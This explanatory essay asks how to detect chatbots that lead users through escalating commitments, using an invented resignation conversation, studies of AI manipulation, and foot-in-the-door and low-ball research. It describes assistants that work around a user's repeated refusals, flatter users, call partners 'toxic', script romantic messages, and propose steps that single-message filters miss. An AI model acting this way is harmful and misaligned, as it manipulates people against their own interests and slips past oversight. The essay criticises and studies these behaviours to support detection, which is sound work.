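# Detecting when an AI, rather than the user, escalates a person's commitments step by step

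## What AI-led escalation is and how it differs from guidance

In AI-led escalation, a person talking with a chatbot commits to a course of action step by step, and the chatbot suggests most of the steps. Each step may look harmless on its own, but people ask chatbots about jobs, money, health and relationships, where the last step can be hard to undo. To detect the pattern, an observer has to work out from the record of the conversation who was leading.

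An invented conversation shows why that is difficult. A person unhappy at work opens a chat with an AI assistant. By the end of the conversation, the person has written a private list of grievances, drafted a resignation letter, told a colleague that they are leaving, and sent the letter. We treat these four steps as equal increases in commitment.

In version A, the person already has the idea for the list and asks the AI to help put it in order. The AI does that, then offers to turn the list into a resignation letter, which the person "doesn't have to send". Once the draft exists, the AI suggests telling a trusted colleague, because saying it aloud might be a relief. The person does, and the colleague is kind about it. The AI then says that the letter is ready and the hard part is over, and proposes sending it, which the person does.

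In version B, the person only complains at first. The AI suggests writing a list, and then a draft letter, to find out how leaving would feel. The person initiates the next two steps, saying first that they will tell a colleague and, after doing so, that they will send the letter that night. The AI agrees both times and corrects the date on the letter.

| Step | Who proposes it in version A | Who proposes it in version B |
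|---|---|---|
| Writing a private list of grievances | Person | AI |
| Drafting a resignation letter | AI | AI |
| Telling a colleague | AI | Person |
| Sending the letter | AI | Person |

Each row of the table is a commitment step, a point in a conversation at which the person says, agrees to or does something that binds them more than before. The initiator of a step is whoever first proposed it, the AI or the person. The initiator may not be the one who carries it out, since in both versions it is the person who resigns. The trajectory is the full sequence of messages in the conversation.

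AI-led escalation is a series of growing commitment steps in which the AI first proposed the steps that carry most of the weight. In user-led escalation, the person proposes the steps and the AI follows or agrees. The AI-led share is the fraction of commitment steps that the AI initiated. If every step counts as one, this share is 3/4 in version A and 2/4 in version B, so version A is AI-led and version B is a tie. Most people would still call version B the person's own doing, presumably because the two steps the person proposed are the ones that are hard to take back. Irreversibility weights account for this by giving each step a number from 0 to 1 for how much of the earlier position is permanently lost after it.

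### Why a check of single messages passes both versions

A safety filter that reads the AI's messages one at a time would flag nothing in either version. A careers adviser might well offer to help with a letter that nobody has to send, or suggest confiding in a colleague. The AI tells no lies and makes no threats, and the message containing the finished letter is ordinary office writing.

Making the filter stricter does not help much. Suppose it gives each message *m* a harm score *f(m)* based on that message alone, and raises an alarm when the highest score in the conversation passes some limit. Shuffling the messages would not change the highest score, so the filter cannot detect who proposed a step first. "Here is a draft of your resignation letter" can read the same whether the person asked for a draft or the AI talked them into one. A filter could be trained to detect suggestions, but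 it would flag nearly every useful reply a chatbot gives, and it still could not detect whether the person had raised the idea three messages earlier.

Order also matters because people agree to a large request more often after agreeing to a small one, which psychologists call the foot-in-the-door effect. If an AI opened with "resign tonight," the user would probably refuse.

Someone reading messages one at a time would also miss the escalation in a scene imagined in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026). A user has made a serious mistake at work and owes the manager a written account by morning. At midnight, the user tells the assistant that they are tired. The assistant sympathises and mentions the deadline. When the user repeats that they are tired, the assistant lists past achievements and promises that the job will take half an hour. The user refuses outright,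 and the assistant produces an outline so that only the details are missing. After several more refusals, the user gives in and makes coffee. Most of the replies are considerate when read individually, but the sequence shows the assistant treating each refusal as a reason to find a better way to persuade the user. The paper makes a conceptual argument without data, so the scene is not evidence of how often this happens.

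A real example is harder to judge than an imagined one. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, a 2026 position paper by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, draws on chat logs, interviews and test conversations. It describes a chatbot that encouraged a user to stop communicating with someone they knew. The chatbot said ghosting could be "a necessary boundary" and then supplied wording for ending the contact. That looks like version A, a proposal followed by help that makes it easy to carry out. However, the paper does not report whether the user had already talked of breaking off contact, so it is unclear whether the user or the chatbot was the initiator.

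Most research on the safety of long conversations studies the opposite case, in which a user pressures a model over many messages until it does something it would have refused at the start.

### Coaching, tutoring and therapy also go by small steps

A high AI-led share does not by itself mean that anything went wrong. A mathematics tutor chooses nearly every exercise, so the tutor's share of the steps is close to 1, and this is not a problem. A therapist treating a fear of spiders may have the patient look at a photograph, then stand in a room with a spider in a jar, then hold the jar. Each step makes the next one easier, which is also what makes version A worrying. A careers coach could even take a client through version A's four steps, from list to letter, and help the client by doing so.

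One difference is whether the person knows where the steps are going. The patient knew from the first session that the steps would end with a spider. In version A, the AI introduced the letter as something that need not be sent, then proposed sending it two steps later. The AI may not have been hiding a plan, since a chatbot can produce one reasonable-looking reply after another with no end point in view. A chatbot therefore has to disclose where a step could foreseeably lead, as well as any intention behind it. For example, if it suggests telling a colleague, it should mention that the colleague may tell others, which would make staying more awkward.

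The tutor's pupil also signed up for the examination, while the person in version A asked for help with a list. Around the second step, resigning replaced that aim, and no one asked whether it should. A goal chosen partway through still counts, though. If the AI had stopped after the draft to ask whether the person wanted to leave or wanted the job to change, and the person had answered "leave", the last two steps would have served a goal the person had chosen, even with the AI still proposing them.

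The AI also appeals to momentum when it says "The hard part is over," which gives no reason to resign. The same line would work equally well for a good decision and a disastrous one. The AI could instead have asked about savings, the notice period, or whether a transfer would solve the problem.

Whether the person later endorses the commitment is the most natural test, but also the hardest to use. That endorsement isn't available during the conversation, and the conversation itself can produce it. Yao's tired user, for example, finishes the report feeling a little proud and trusting the assistant more than before. Someone who has resigned has strong motives to think well of resigning. A stricter test is whether the person would endorse *how they got there* after reading the whole record from the start, but a live monitor can only guess at the answer.

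These criteria can conflict, so a case shouldn't be judged by counting how many it passes and fails. In Yao's scene, the destination is clear, the user originally asked for help with the report, and the user is content afterwards. But the user repeatedly withdraws the choice and the assistant works around the withdrawal, which seems enough to condemn what it does. Conversely, a tutor who doesn't mention the next three exercises has done nothing wrong if the pupil can see the point of each one and is free to stop.

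### Persuasion and manipulation

Several philosophers also distinguish persuasion from manipulation by what the influence appeals to. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of manipulation by AI, bases its working definitions on a 2024 taxonomy by El-Sayed and colleagues. In this framework, persuasion is any influence directed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion has transparent goals, offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and leaves the person room to think. It succeeds only if the reasons survive the person's own scrutiny.

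On this account, manipulation is also a kind of persuasion, one that deliberately bypasses or degrades the person's capacity to reason. The manipulator may exploit a bias or mental shortcut, or misrepresent information so that informed reasoning never starts. Akbulut and colleagues draw this description from Susser and colleagues, among others. They take from the philosopher Robert Noggle the idea that manipulation induces a "faulty mental state" in its target. In the resignation case, that state might be a false belief about the employer, but it could as easily be an unwarranted sense of urgency or guilt about wasting the AI's drafts. Deception, which aims to create false beliefs, is therefore only one form of manipulation. Coercion and nudging are distinct from it, since coercion forcibly narrows the options and nudging changes how they are presented.

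Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm is damage to a person's deliberation itself, and manipulation always involves it. Following Noggle, they call manipulation *pro tanto* harmful, meaning that the harm counts against the act even when something else outweighs it. Outcome harm occurs only if the manipulation changes a belief or behaviour and the change goes against the person's own interests.

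In the resignation example, who led, whether the AI manipulated the person, and whether the outcome was bad are separate questions. Suppose the AI in version A invents a rumour of layoffs to hurry the person along. If the person lands a better job within a month, or sees through the rumour and stays put, there is process harm but no outcome harm. Now suppose the AI gives honest reasons for all three proposals and is frank about the risks, but the person still ends up out of work. The AI led and the outcome was bad, but it did not manipulate the person. In version B, the person takes over after the draft is written, but the AI could have used flattery to get it written. Identifying who led therefore does not establish whether the AI was manipulative, and a detector needs to assess both.

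The definition fits chatbots imperfectly because it includes the word "deliberately", and whether a language model does anything deliberately is open to dispute. Hiniker and colleagues avoid this problem by looking at whose interests a design serves. Their relationship-based deceptive patterns are interface patterns that exploit the human impulse to build relationships, so that users act in the product's interests and against or apart from their own. In one such pattern, the chatbot affirms the request, answers it, and then suggests something further. Hiniker and colleagues think this follow-up offer can lead users into undesirable or inappropriate actions merely to keep the exchange going. "Shall I turn this into a letter?" could be such an offer, even if the model has no intention to manipulate. An observer can look in the transcript for who initiated a step without settling what the model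 intended.

The other imperfect fit concerns honest influence. Akbulut and colleagues explicitly leave aside the circumstances in which rational persuasion may cause harm. That omission is important for escalation because an AI can give only true and relevant reasons and still, by choosing which step to raise next, determine which questions the person considers, as in version A, where nobody raises the option of staying.

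### Do adults who ask for direction have a complaint?

Some people want to be led. A person who tells a chatbot "I can't think straight, just tell me what to do next" has exercised their judgment by handing part of it over, as people do with a doctor or a mountain guide. If the AI answers and the person follows, it is hard to see how either has wronged the other. Refusing to answer could be disrespectful, since it treats an adult as unfit to decide whose advice to take.

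If someone asks for help resigning, knows that each step leads there, and gets honest reasons along the way, it is no cause for alarm that the AI led three quarters or even all of the steps. A detection method that can't recognize such a request will flag good coaching as escalation.

But a request for direction has a limited scope. The person in version A asked for help ordering a list, which is not a request to be led into quitting a job. Even a broad request leaves some things out. A client who tells a financial adviser "you decide" can still object if the adviser invents a deadline, because the client handed over the choice of investment but did not agree to be misled about the situation. People can also withdraw a request, as Yao's user does several times.

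The objection leaves open how to classify a request for direction that comes late in the conversation. Suppose that in version A the person, with the draft letter in front of them, asks "So what now?" and the AI proposes telling a colleague. Taken alone, the exchange is an adult getting the advice they wanted. But when the earlier conversation is included, the AI's own proposal produced the request. This second reading seems closer to the truth if the person had shown no interest in leaving before the draft, and the first if they had, so choosing between them requires looking at what came before the request.

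### What the EU AI Act prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans certain manipulative AI practices. *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, breaks the ban into conditions that must all be met. Someone must place an AI system on the market, put it into service or use it. The system must deploy subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and these must have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Under the Act, the distortion must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.

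The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says the ban on manipulation applies even when there is no intention to manipulate. The words "or the effect" support this reading, although "purposefully" might suggest that the ban covers only those who set out to manipulate.

Version A would probably still fall outside the ban. Friendly suggestions are not subliminal, and calling them manipulative techniques would take some argument. Whether losing a salary is significant harm depends on the person's savings and prospects. It would be hardest to prove that the person would not otherwise have resigned. The online guide *EU AI Act prohibited practices* remarks that the actual thresholds are far too narrow to cover most of the consumer internet, although a ban on "manipulative AI" sounds as if it would.

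In Akbulut and colleagues' terms, the Act defines harmful manipulation mainly by outcome harm. They argue that testing before release must also examine process harm, because the model's behaviour is what testers can reliably observe at that stage. They add that small harms to many individuals may add up to a large harm to society. Both arguments also apply to escalation, where a developer can count an AI's proposals long before anyone knows how the resignations turned out.

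### What OpenAI's Model Spec asks for

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, comes closer to addressing the problem. OpenAI already aimed to avoid "steering users with an agenda" in an earlier edition, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. The edition of 29 October 2026 makes human agency one of five organising values. This means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the document.

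The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), compared the revised Model Spec with the August edition and describes a worked example. A user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. Placing the order straight away and flatly refusing both violate the Spec. The model should instead ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait a little before deciding. The Spec also requires the model to distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and cautions against turning a request for help into an unwanted lecture.

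*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes another passage that closely fits the resignation letter. It says that a user might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email, and that the model can raise such considerations but should not treat its own forecast of where the user will end up as "a decision the user has already made". Under this guidance, the AI in version B would ask about the person's plans before correcting the date, then leave the sending to them. In version A, the AI's whole course of action would conflict with the guidance if the AI took a list of grievances for a wish to leave and began acting on that wish.

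This is in some tension with the Spec's other aims. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the announcement of the new edition, calls for models that understand people's intentions and values, not only their specific instructions. A model that infers intentions has more occasions to propose things nobody asked for. Under the Spec, the model may raise a consideration but must leave the decision to the user, and an AI in version A could claim to have done that three times in a row. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases. The lava cake is arguably one of them, since the user had stated a rule in advance and the model only had to remember it, whereas the person with the list of grievances had stated no rule.

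## Why small commitments lead to larger ones

Who proposed each step in the resignation conversation matters much more if taking one step makes the next harder to refuse. Someone who has just written a list of grievances, for example, may find it harder to turn down a proposed letter. Psychologists have tested this idea since 1966, mostly by having strangers ask people for favours. On average, a small request makes people more likely to grant a larger one. But the effect is modest and doesn't always appear, and few of the experiments resemble a conversation with a chatbot.

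### Soap questions and an ugly sign

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the first two experiments on the foot-in-the-door effect in 1966. *The safe-driving sign study*, a post on the textbook publisher Macmillan Learning's blog, gives the details from a close rereading of their paper. In one experiment, a caller from a "California Consumers' Group" telephoned Palo Alto housewives picked at random from the directory. Three days later, the women were asked for something much larger, to let five or six men into their homes for two hours to count and classify the household products. The groups differed only in what happened on the first call.

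| First call | Agreed to the two-hour visit |
|---|---|
| Request to answer questions about soap, then the questions | 52.8% |
| Request to answer questions about soap, but no questions | 33.3% |
| Description of the group and its survey, no request | 27.8% |
| No first call | 22% |

Hearing about the group made little difference, so familiarity with the caller explains only a small part of the effect. Most of the increase came when the women answered the questions.

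Dolinski (2016) writes in *Techniques of Social Influence* that the vast majority agreed to the soap questions, but the figure in the 1966 paper is about two thirds. None of the women who refused the questions later agreed to the visit. Since the 52.8% is a share of all the women, including those who refused the questions, roughly four in five of those who agreed to the questions must also have agreed to the visit. Comparing that higher figure with the control group's would be misleading, because people who agree to a telephone survey are probably more obliging to begin with. Chat logs present the same problem, since people who take up an AI's first suggestion may already differ from those who ignore it.

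In the other experiment, Freedman and Fraser assigned whole blocks of homes to different first requests. They asked residents either to display a three-inch sign or to sign a petition, about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. Two weeks later, different researchers, who did not know which request a household had received, asked to put a huge, badly lettered safe-driving sign in the front garden for at least a week. In the control group, four of 24 people (16.7%) agreed. Among residents first asked to display the small safe-driving sign, 76% agreed. Just under 48% agreed after each of the other three requests.

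The second visitor was a stranger to the residents, so they can't have agreed simply out of politeness to someone they had already helped. More surprisingly, signing a petition about scenery made people more willing to accept a sign about driving. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who grant a small request start to see themselves as the kind of person who does such things.

### Six processes that a first step may set off

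In a 1999 review, the social psychologist Jerry Burger discussed six processes, arguing that several are at work and that some can cancel others out.

Freedman and Fraser's suggestion became known as self-perception, after Daryl Bem's theory that people partly infer their own attitudes from what they do, much as an onlooker would. Dolinski gives the example of a woman who watches soap operas every day and concludes from this that she likes them. Similarly, a person looking at their own resignation letter might conclude that they want to leave.

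Attribution concerns the cause people assign to their own agreement. Seymour Uranowitz tested this in 1975, in an experiment that Dolinski describes. A man asked shoppers to guard his bag while he looked for something he had lost, which was either a wallet or a one-dollar bill. Soon afterwards, someone else dropped a parcel in front of them. Among shoppers who had guarded the bag, 80% pointed out the parcel if the man had lost a dollar, and 45% did if he had lost a wallet. Among shoppers who had guarded nothing, 35% did. Because a lost dollar, unlike a lost wallet, is not reason enough to help, the helper has to look for the reason in their own character.

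Some people also dislike acting inconsistently. Guadagno, Asher and colleagues (2001) found in *When Saying Yes Leads to Saying No* that a strong preference for consistency could overcome people's resistance to a second request that came too soon, if they were reminded of their earlier helpfulness. A chatbot gives such a reminder when it says "you've already written the letter."

Commitment is the feeling of being bound to an action or to the person who asked for it. Psychologists who study commitment generally think it forms only when people feel free to refuse and have no outside reason to agree.

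Conformity plays a role because people infer from a request what others do. If an AI remarks that many people find it helpful to confide in a colleague, confiding in one starts to seem normal.

Reactance works in the opposite direction. People who feel pushed may refuse in order to recover their freedom, even if they would have agreed to the same request without the push.

These accounts make different predictions about three things that an experimenter can vary.

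| Process | Payment for the first step | A longer delay | A new requester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-perception | Weakens the effect | Little change | Little change |
| Attribution | Weakens the effect | Little change while the person remembers why they agreed | Little change |
| Consistency | Weakens the effect if the money explains the first act | Weakens the effect as the first act fades from mind | Little change |
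| Commitment | Weakens the effect | Little change while the commitment lasts | Weakens the effect if the person felt bound to the requester |
| Conformity | Little change | Little change | Little change if the request is of the same kind |
| Reactance | No clear prediction | Strengthens the effect, because the pressure eases | Strengthens the effect |

Payment weakens the effect. In 1979, Miron Zuckerman and colleagues telephoned people to ask for five minutes of their time on pedestrian safety, and offered half of them $1.50. Two days later, another caller asked for a 25-minute interview about household products. Of the people first asked to help without payment, 64.3% agreed, compared with 33.3% of those offered money and 45% of people who had received no earlier call. This result supports self-perception, but four of the explanations in the table predict it, so it doesn't show which of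 them is correct.

In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) had the larger request come either at once or two days later, and from either the same person or someone new. Compliance was higher than in the control group in every combination except when the same person asked again straight away, which is also how a chatbot asks. Reactance explains this exception well. However, Dolinski reports that Peter Reingen collected more donations from students in 1978 by first asking them a few survey questions in the same encounter, so an immediate second request doesn't always backfire.

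A 1995 experiment by Donald Gorassini and James Olson casts doubt on self-perception, the best-known explanation of the effect. They tested whether the people who come to see themselves differently are also the ones who go on to agree. After doing a small favour, participants rated themselves as more altruistic than a control group did, and they were more willing to take part in a long experiment. But those whose self-image had changed were no more likely than the control group to agree to the larger request, and most of those who agreed had not changed their self-image.

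Some evidence from children fits self-perception better. Nancy Eisenberg and colleagues reasoned that children under seven can't yet infer what they are like from their own behaviour, so the technique should fail on them. They asked children to give up a prize coupon for poor children and, a day or two later, to sort coloured paper for sick children instead of playing. Giving up a coupon made no difference to later helping at five or six, but it made a clear difference at ten or eleven. Dolinski doubts that this settles much, because the technique may instead work by changing people's general attitude to helping, and young children may be equally unable to make that change.

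Gorassini and Olson's result suggests that someone monitoring a chatbot would miss many of the people influenced by the first step if they looked only for moments when a person starts describing themselves differently ("I suppose I'm someone who walks away"). That check would be enough if self-perception fully explained the effect, but the mechanism is uncertain.

### How large the effect is

*Sequential‐Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), a meta-analysis by Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon, measured the foot-in-the-door effect as the correlation between receiving the small request and agreeing to the large one, and found that it was .17 "even under optimal conditions". If half of the people in an experiment agree to the large request, a correlation of .17 means that about 41.5% agree without the small request and 58.5% agree with it. Freedman and Fraser's results correspond to correlations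 of about .32 for the soap questions and .59 for the matching signs. The meta-analysis also found that the technique worked only with prosocial topics, such as a charity or a public good, and that the delay between requests made no difference.

Dolinski cites a 1983 meta-analysis by Arthur Beaman and colleagues, which covered more studies than an earlier review and found less definite support for self-perception. It also found that the delay and the difficulty of the first request mattered little. Burger's 1999 review found the effect across the literature, and again found that a reward for the first step weakened it.

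The most recent large synthesis is *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024). For foot-in-the-door studies with prosocial requests, they report a Hedges' g of −0.44 (95% confidence interval −0.59 to −0.29). Hedges' g is the difference between two groups in standard deviations, and the minus sign here means that people stayed consistent with their first act. The effect corresponds to an r of roughly .21, close to the 1984 figure. Ferguson and colleagues excluded studies with morally neutral requests, such as market research, so the estimate doesn't cover them.

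Their other results give less support to the idea that one step generally leads to another. Outside the foot-in-the-door studies, a good first act did not reliably lead to further good acts. In experiments that measured bad behaviour afterwards, a good first act led to more bad behaviour, as if people had earned some leeway (g = 0.25). When the first act was bad, people did not reliably continue to behave badly.

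A small step can also make a larger one less likely by satisfying the motive for it. In *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?*, Moussaoui, Blondé and colleagues (2022) had students read a story about either helping an old person or trying to impress an interviewer. They then asked some students to wear a badge supporting blood donation, and asked all of them to volunteer for a campaign. After the story about helping, the odds of volunteering were about four times as high with the badge request as without it. After the story about impressing someone, the badge made no detectable difference. However, the difference between the two story conditions was not itself statistically significant. Across all three of their studies, an initial act of support generally increased further support when people had the cause in mind, and had no effect or a negative one when they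 were thinking about how they looked to others.

The person in the resignation example might be in either position. Writing the list could make leaving feel more real, or it could relieve enough frustration for them to go back to work on Monday. A monitor that treats every small step as progress towards the last one will misjudge the people whom a small step makes less likely to continue.

### Two replications

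Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski repeated the household-products experiment in Poland and Ukraine (*The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, 2020). In 2003, making a small request first raised compliance with the larger one in Ukraine but not in Poland. In 2013, it had no significant effect in either country. They note that no later study has found an effect as large as Freedman and Fraser's original one.

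This is a failure of one procedure, and that procedure is dated. Compliance dropped between 2003 and 2013, and a post on Macmillan Learning's blog suggests that few women would now let five or six strange men into their homes after a phone call. If hardly anyone agrees in any group, the effect of a small first request is hard to detect. The result therefore doesn't overturn the meta-analyses, but it suggests that an effect found with one kind of request in one decade may not appear with another kind or in another decade, and switching to a chatbot is a bigger change than moving from California to Poland.

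The other replication tested a related idea, the theory of cognitive dissonance, in which people who freely act against their own opinion feel an unpleasant tension and relieve it by changing the opinion. The classic test is to have people write an essay for a view they don't hold. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance*, ran it in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants. Under the theory, people with a strong sense of choice about writing the essay should change their attitudes more than people with little, but the two groups' attitudes afterwards did not differ significantly.

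Yet both groups differed from people who had written about something neutral, so writing the essay seems to have had some effect whether or not people felt free. They may have persuaded themselves while thinking up arguments. If so, it could matter who writes the text in a conversation with an AI. In version A, the person supplies the grievances and the AI turns them into a letter. Writing the case for leaving might change the person's mind more than reading the AI's draft, although Vaidis and colleagues didn't compare writing with reading.

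### Raising the price after someone agrees

Car dealers use a related trick that psychologists call the low-ball procedure. The salesperson agrees on a price with the customer, then pretends to discover that the car will cost $500 more. The request stays the same but its terms get worse, whereas the foot-in-the-door technique follows a small request with a new, larger one.

*The low-ball compliance procedure* (Burger and Caputo, 2015) pooled 19 published studies. With the low-ball procedure, 53.7% of people agreed to the less favorable terms, compared with 32.6% of those who heard these terms from the start. The odds of agreeing were 2.41 times as high. These figures come from adding up participants across the studies. The search covered only academic journals, so any unpublished failures are missing.

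The letter in version A works similarly, because agreeing to a draft has greater consequences once the AI proposes sending it.

Burger and Caputo discuss three explanations: commitment to the action, commitment to the person who asked, and the wish not to look insincere. The effect shrank or disappeared when a different person made the more demanding request, and it weakened when the experimenter interrupted people before they could say yes aloud. With a chatbot, the requester is always the same and the person's "yes" is always on record, which resembles the conditions in which the procedure works best. It is unclear whether people mind looking insincere to a chatbot.

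The procedure works less well when the cost rises steeply. In a 1989 study, Wang, Brownstein and Katzev asked people for a total of $2 for the American Cancer Society. Of those asked for $2 at the outset, 26.3% gave it. Among those first asked for less, 40.5% gave the full $2 when the request began at $1.50, 18.9% when it began at $1, and 10.8% when it began at 50 cents. Each group had fewer than 40 people, so these percentages are rough. But Burger and Caputo found the same pattern in the few other studies that allowed the comparison. When the cost went up by at least half, people in the low-ball condition agreed slightly less often than the controls, although that difference could be chance.

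This may be the best argument that the number of steps matters. If people balk at a large jump, someone who wants them to make a large commitment has to lead them there in smaller steps. In version A, the draft and the talk with the colleague are intermediate steps. However, the low-ball studies increased the demands on people only once, so they can't show that several small increases lead to a larger commitment than one does.

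### Throwing good money after bad

People can also escalate with nobody urging them on. In a 1976 experiment, the organisational psychologist Barry Staw asked business students to play an executive dividing research money between a company's divisions. Students who had chosen a division themselves and then learned that it had done badly gave it more new money than students who had taken over somebody else's failing choice. Staw called this escalation of commitment and attributed it to people's desire to justify their earlier decisions.

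Unlike the foot-in-the-door effect, Staw's can occur without anyone making requests, because it needs only a person with a past decision to defend. The user may therefore lead every step of a conversation in which commitments keep growing, while the AI only does the arithmetic. In version B, the person who has told a colleague they are leaving may send the letter because they feel that backing out would look foolish. An observer who saw only the growing commitments could easily blame the AI.

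Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments are a famous case of the opposite kind. Participants believed they were giving another volunteer electric shocks, which rose from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. An experimenter told them to continue whenever they hesitated. In the best-known version, most continued to the maximum. In the terms used for the resignation conversation, the experimenter was the initiator of every step.

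Small increments may help explain why Milgram's participants kept going. Someone who has just given 150 volts has no obvious reason to stop at 165, and each shock makes it harder to say that the previous one was acceptable but this one is not. But Milgram kept the graded series even as he changed many other features of the set-up, such as how close the victim and the experimenter were, so his results can't separate the effect of gradual steps from that of the experimenter's authority. Ferguson and colleagues' finding that one bad act doesn't reliably lead to another is also evidence that the increments weren't the only cause, though their experiments rarely had anyone standing over the participant.

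### "But you are free to refuse"

If commitment forms only when people feel free, telling them they are free should make them more likely to comply. For this reason, Moussaoui and colleagues reminded students that they could decline the badge. Other researchers have tested the reminder on its own, usually by adding "but you are free to accept or refuse" to a request for money or help.

Fillon, Souchet and colleagues (2023), in *The Effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique*, combined 52 experiments with 19,528 participants. The pooled effect was g = 0.44, with a confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.51. But they judged only seven of the studies to have a low risk of bias. In those seven, the effect was 0.11, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.40, which is compatible with either no effect or a useful one.

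They also estimated that 6% of such experiments, including any unpublished ones, would be expected to give a significant result. If the technique did nothing, false positives alone would produce 5%. So the published successes probably come from a much larger number of attempts, and the pooled estimate of 0.44 is too high, perhaps by a lot.

In version A, the AI says that the person "doesn't have to send" the letter. The original theory would treat this remark as a clever way to apply pressure, but the better evidence suggests it may simply be true and considerate. A detector that penalised reminders that people are free to choose would discourage AIs from giving them because of an effect that may not exist.

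The foot-in-the-door figure of 0.44 deserves some of the same suspicion, because research on both techniques relies heavily on small field experiments about petitions, surveys and donations, and the two share part of their theory. The foot-in-the-door effect has a longer record and several meta-analyses behind it, so it is unlikely to vanish altogether, but the true average could well be smaller than the published one.

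### From two favours to many suggestions

Sequential requests can work even when people cannot see or hear whoever is asking. In *Fund-Raising on the Web* (2001), 1,008 people were invited to visit a humanitarian organisation's website. The site asked some of them to sign a petition and then to donate, and asked the others only to donate. More people complied with the donation request when the petition came first. In another experiment, Nicolas Guéguen e-mailed students to ask for help with saving a file, and afterwards they were more willing to fill in an online survey for him.

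Still, the donors and the students were doing someone else a favour. Part of the pressure to agree to a charity's request is that refusing lets the charity down. An AI that suggests resigning is giving advice about the person's own life, and nobody loses out if the person declines. The 1984 meta-analysis found that the technique needed a prosocial topic, which resigning from a job is not. A companion chatbot that presents itself as a friend might restore some of that pressure if users come to feel that turning down its ideas would hurt it.

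Dolinski describes one study that more closely resembles a personal conversation. In 1991, Jacob Hornik and Tamar Zaig ran a telephone survey with questions that people dislike answering, such as those about income and pornography. When the interviewer began with personal but less invasive questions, people's willingness to answer rose by a double-digit margin. People disclose things to chatbots in much the same gradual way, and the chatbot can then base its next suggestion on what they have disclosed. However, answering a question is a far smaller commitment than leaving a job.

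Another gap in the research is how the number of steps changes the effect. *Commitment and Consistency* (Isenberg and Brauer, 2014) reports that many common commitment strategies use one preparatory act before the request that matters, while some use several. A chatbot can make dozens of suggestions in an evening. The effects of successive steps might add up, level off after the first, or turn into reactance once the person notices a pattern. An experiment that randomly assigned people to receive either a series of escalating AI suggestions or only the last one would measure this directly.

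People may feel less bound by steps an AI proposes than by steps they propose themselves. Paying people weakens the foot-in-the-door effect, apparently because payment gives them an outside explanation for what they did, and "the AI suggested it" is also an outside explanation. If that reasoning holds, a person who remembers that the AI suggested the letter should feel freer to drop it. The danger would be greatest for someone who has forgotten, or never noticed, that the idea wasn't theirs. Telling a colleague would then be the riskiest of the middle steps, because public agreement binds people more strongly than private agreement and the colleague will assume the decision was the person's own.

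Even if the averages carry over, we can infer little from them about any one conversation. In the 1984 estimate, 58.5% of people agreed after a small request and 41.5% agreed without one. If the small request discouraged nobody from agreeing, about 71% of the people who agreed after it would have agreed anyway. The chance that the person in version A would have agreed anyway could be higher or lower, depending on how much they already wanted to leave.

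## How chatbots come to lead, and what real conversations show

In most of the experiments on small requests, the person asking planned from the start to request a larger favour. A chatbot can lead someone through a similar sequence without any such plan. It only needs a few habits that make its replies seem helpful and that happen to encourage more commitment more often than less.

### Offers, scripts, agreement and authority

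One such habit is ending a reply with a follow-up offer, which Hiniker and colleagues classify as a deceptive pattern. The chatbot, rather than the user, then proposes the next step. A user can accept "Shall I turn this into a letter?" with one word, but a user who would rather wait a week has to think of that option and say so.

An assistant's offers tend to move a person towards acting because it offers what it can produce. After sorting a list of grievances about a job, it can produce a resignation letter, a speech for telling the family or a list of vacancies, but it can't produce a week's reflection. Suppose it makes ten offers in an evening and the person accepts three. The person has taken three steps towards leaving, all initiated by the AI, and the seven refusals haven't moved them back. This would happen even if the AI had no preference between resigning and staying. To measure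 how much the offers matter, an experimenter could give some users the same replies without the closing offer.

An assistant also removes an obstacle when it writes the whole text for the user. Someone writing their own resignation letter may struggle to explain why they are leaving, and so discover a problem before they send it. If the assistant writes the letter, they may miss that problem. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations with Claude, the assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, which employed two of the four authors. In one group of conversations, the AI wrote complete romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. It chose the emojis, told users how many hours to wait before replying, estimated their chances and planned the steps towards physical contact. Users asked "what should I say" or "give me the script", took the text with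 few changes or none, and came back for the next instruction. (The study's quotations are illustrative, not verbatim, to protect privacy.) The user starts each round, but the AI chooses what to say and when to take the next step.

An assistant can also move people forward by agreeing with them. It has only the employee's account of the manager. If it responds to the list of grievances with "that's gaslighting", it hasn't proposed a step, but leaving may start to look like the only self-respecting response. Sharma and colleagues found that in conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, the risk came mostly from the AI's flattering agreement and seldom from fabrication. The beliefs were most often about what another person thought or felt. In conversations about romantic relationships, the AI called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic". Such a label isn't a commitment step, so it isn't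 counted in the AI-led share, however much it contributes to the next step.

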